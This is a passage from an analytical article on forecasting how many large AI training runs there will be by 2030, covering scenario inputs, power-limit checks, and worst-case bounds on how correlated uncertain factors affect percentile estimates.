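| Hardware cost of the largest run's cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
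| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI chose the values by starting from historical trends and considering developers' building plans and limits on power and chips. It also asked 13 of its staff to forecast two of the inputs. The median scenario extends past trends. In the conservative scenario, progress is disappointing, and investment stops growing once developers finish the clusters already under construction. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy.

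These stories make it easier to judge whether the values are plausible together, for example whether a slump in investment would leave only three models near the largest run. Epoch AI concedes that low investment and high concentration are not necessarily likely to occur together, and chose the combination because it produces the lowest counts.

But the scenarios do not come with probabilities. Even if each of the three aggressive values has a 10% chance of being exceeded, 528 models could be a one-in-ten outcome if the inputs always move together, or a one-in-a-thousand outcome if they are independent.

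Epoch AI draws 80% intervals around each scenario, but they reflect uncertainty only in the inputs that stay the same in all three: hardware price-performance, run length and the historical distribution of compute among models. They would be too narrow for the whole forecast. The scenarios also leave out interactions between investment, hardware and run length.

### Checking the total

Scenarios are easy to test against physical limits. Epoch AI had specified investment only for the largest run, so it checked whether the world could power all the training runs in each scenario. It added up the training compute of all the models forecast for a given year and divided the total by what one leading chip could do in that year. This gave the number of chips needed, which it multiplied by the power each would need.

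Epoch AI's first median and aggressive scenarios needed too much power in 2030, so it cut investment in the largest run from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario and from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Training then needed around 50 gigawatts in the median scenario, half of the 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected to be available for all AI worldwide. The aggressive scenario still needed 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI called plausible but unlikely. If power is proportional to investment, the original versions would have needed about 75 and 1,400 gigawatts.

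A check on the total can rule out a combination of values that each look reasonable alone. A $300 billion cluster might be feasible in 2030 if few other developers were training large models. In the median scenario, however, all the models together use about five times as much compute as the largest run, so increasing the size of the largest run also increases the size of every other run near the frontier.

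The check doesn't show which value to change. Epoch AI lowered investment, but it could have saved as much power by keeping the $300 billion run and cutting the other models' compute from four times the largest run's to about 2.3 times.

In a simulation, an analyst can apply the same check by discarding every draw that exceeds the limit. Suppose two independent factors are each uncertain by a factor of 2 either way, and available power limits their product to twice its median. Discarding the impossible draws removes 12% of them and leaves a correlation of about −0.2 between the factors in the rest, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the correlation. The 90% interval for the product shrinks from 0.38–2.7 times the original median to 0.36–1.8 times, and the median falls by 9%.

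The limit can be very uncertain. A RAND report that Epoch AI consulted included forecasts of AI power demand in 2030 from 45 to 327 gigawatts. An analyst should therefore draw the limit from a range as well, or the check will exclude some possible outcomes.

### Limits with no assumption about dependence

We can limit the error without assuming anything about dependence. Without the power limit, each of the same two lognormal factors exceeds its 97.5th percentile, which is 2.28 times its median, only 2.5% of the time. So at least 95% of the time neither factor is that high, however they are related, and their product is at most 2.28 × 2.28, or 5.2, times the product of the medians. The 95th percentile of the product therefore can't be higher than that.

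By comparison, the 95th percentile is 2.7 times the median if the factors are independent and 4 times if they are perfectly correlated. Other forms of dependence can be worse than perfect correlation, which maximises the variance of the logarithm of the product but not the product's value at every percentile.

With perfect correlation, both factors reach their 95th percentiles together, so the product's 95th percentile is 2 × 2 = 4. The highest 5% of products range from 4 to much larger values, because the factors' most extreme values also occur together.

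The 95th percentile of the product is higher if the top 5% of one factor is still paired with the top 5% of the other, but in reverse order within that group, so that the highest value of one goes with the lowest value of the other. For example, a factor at its 95.5th percentile is paired with one at its 99.5th, giving a product of 6.0. The smallest product in the group is 5.2, which occurs when both factors are at their 97.5th percentiles. The 95th percentile therefore rises from 4 to 5.2, but the most extreme products are smaller than before.

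| Relationship between the two factors | 95th percentile ÷ median | 99th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Normal copula, correlation 0.5 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Always move together | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| Worst case for the 95th percentile | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Worst case for the 99th percentile | 4.0 | 8.8 |

*VaR-Efficient Portfolios for a Class of Super- and Sub-Exponentially Decaying Assets* also states that value at risk, the finance term for a percentile of losses, is not always highest when assets are perfectly dependent. An analyst who varies a correlation from −1 to 1 will therefore miss some of the possible results.

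*What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (Ferson, 1996) gives an example with two lognormal factors whose medians are 2 and 5. The chance that their product exceeds 14 is 6.5% if they are independent and about twice that if they are strongly positively related. With no assumption about dependence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 25%.

Knowing the correlation may not narrow such limits much. Ferson and colleagues consider two whole numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 25. If the numbers are independent, the chance that their sum is less than 14 is 12.5%. If we know only that their correlation is zero, that chance could be as high as 40%, because many different relationships produce a correlation of zero.

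### When the limits are useful

These limits are too wide for most purposes. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) gives a lending example with 1,000 borrowers, each with a 1% chance of default, and correlations below 0.1. The worst-case 99.9th percentile of losses is 50 times the figure a lender would calculate without having seen a once-in-a-thousand-years event.

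The limits also become harder to calculate as the number of factors grows. For four factors that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 either way, the argument above puts the 95th percentile at no more than 44 times the median, compared with 4 times under independence and 16 times with perfect correlation. The true worst case is lower than 44 times, but *The upper copula capacity* (2026) describes finding it exactly as a difficult problem that researchers are still working on.

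Ferson and colleagues recommend starting with no assumption about dependence and narrowing the result as evidence comes in. That is sensible for a bridge or a reactor, where underestimating a risk could kill people. It is less useful for a central forecast of AI compute, because the worst case requires a very odd relationship between chip supply and a developer's share. Both would have to be high in the same futures, but among those futures, a larger supply would have to go with a smaller share. A boom in demand would not obviously produce that pattern.

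The limits are most useful when the answer to a yes-or-no question is the same under all of them. The central estimate for the hypothetical OpenAI run is 12 times the threshold in California's SB 53. If its four uncertain factors (OpenAI's chips, the allocation, utilization and run length) are lognormal with the same ranges as before, the chance that the run is below the threshold is about 1 in 40,000 with independent errors and 1 in 270 when every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

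With no assumption about dependence, the chance that the run falls below the threshold is at most 7%. For that to happen, at least one of the four factors must be more than 2.13 standard deviations below its median. Each factor has a 1.65% chance of being that low, so the chance that at least one is can't exceed the sum, 6.6%. This bound depends on the ranges for the individual factors being right, and no method for handling dependence can correct a range that is too narrow.

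### Reporting the result

An analyst can combine these methods in a short procedure that lets readers see how much the result depends on guesses about correlation.

1. List every input that enters the calculation more than once, such as a chip price used for several quarters or a world total that also appears in the developer's share. Draw each one once per simulation, or rewrite the formula so that it cancels.
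2. For each remaining pair of factors, write down the likely sign of the correlation, the reason for it and a plausible range. Check that the correlations are possible together.
3. Discard draws that break a known limit, such as shares that add up to more than 100%.
4. Report the interval at several correlations, including zero.
5. Change one pair at a time and state which pair matters most.

In the fourth step for the hypothetical OpenAI run, an analyst might note that the arguments about how developers respond to a boom mostly favor negative correlations between these four factors, but that a common driver raising all four would make the correlations positive.

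| Correlation between every pair | Interval ratio | 90% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.0 | 6.0e26 to 2.4e27 |
| 0 | 7.5 | 4.4e26 to 3.3e27 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 3.1e26 to 4.6e27 |

The fifth step doesn't need a simulation if the factors are lognormal. A given correlation between two factors changes the squared logarithm of the interval ratio in proportion to ln r₁ × ln r₂, so it has the largest effect for the pair with the largest product. In the next table, one correlation changes at a time and the others stay at zero.

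| Pair | Ratio if correlation is −0.5 | Ratio if correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation and utilization | 4.9 | 10.6 |
| Allocation and run length | 5.6 | 9.7 |
| Utilization and run length | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| OpenAI's chips and allocation | 6.1 | 9.0 |
| OpenAI's chips and utilization | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| OpenAI's chips and run length | 6.7 | 8.4 |

For this run, the correlation between allocation and utilization matters most because these two factors have the widest ranges. Learning whether a developer loses efficiency when it gives a run more of its chips would therefore be more useful than learning how any other pair is related. In the 2030 example, the most important pair is chip supply and run length, narrowly ahead of chip supply and share.
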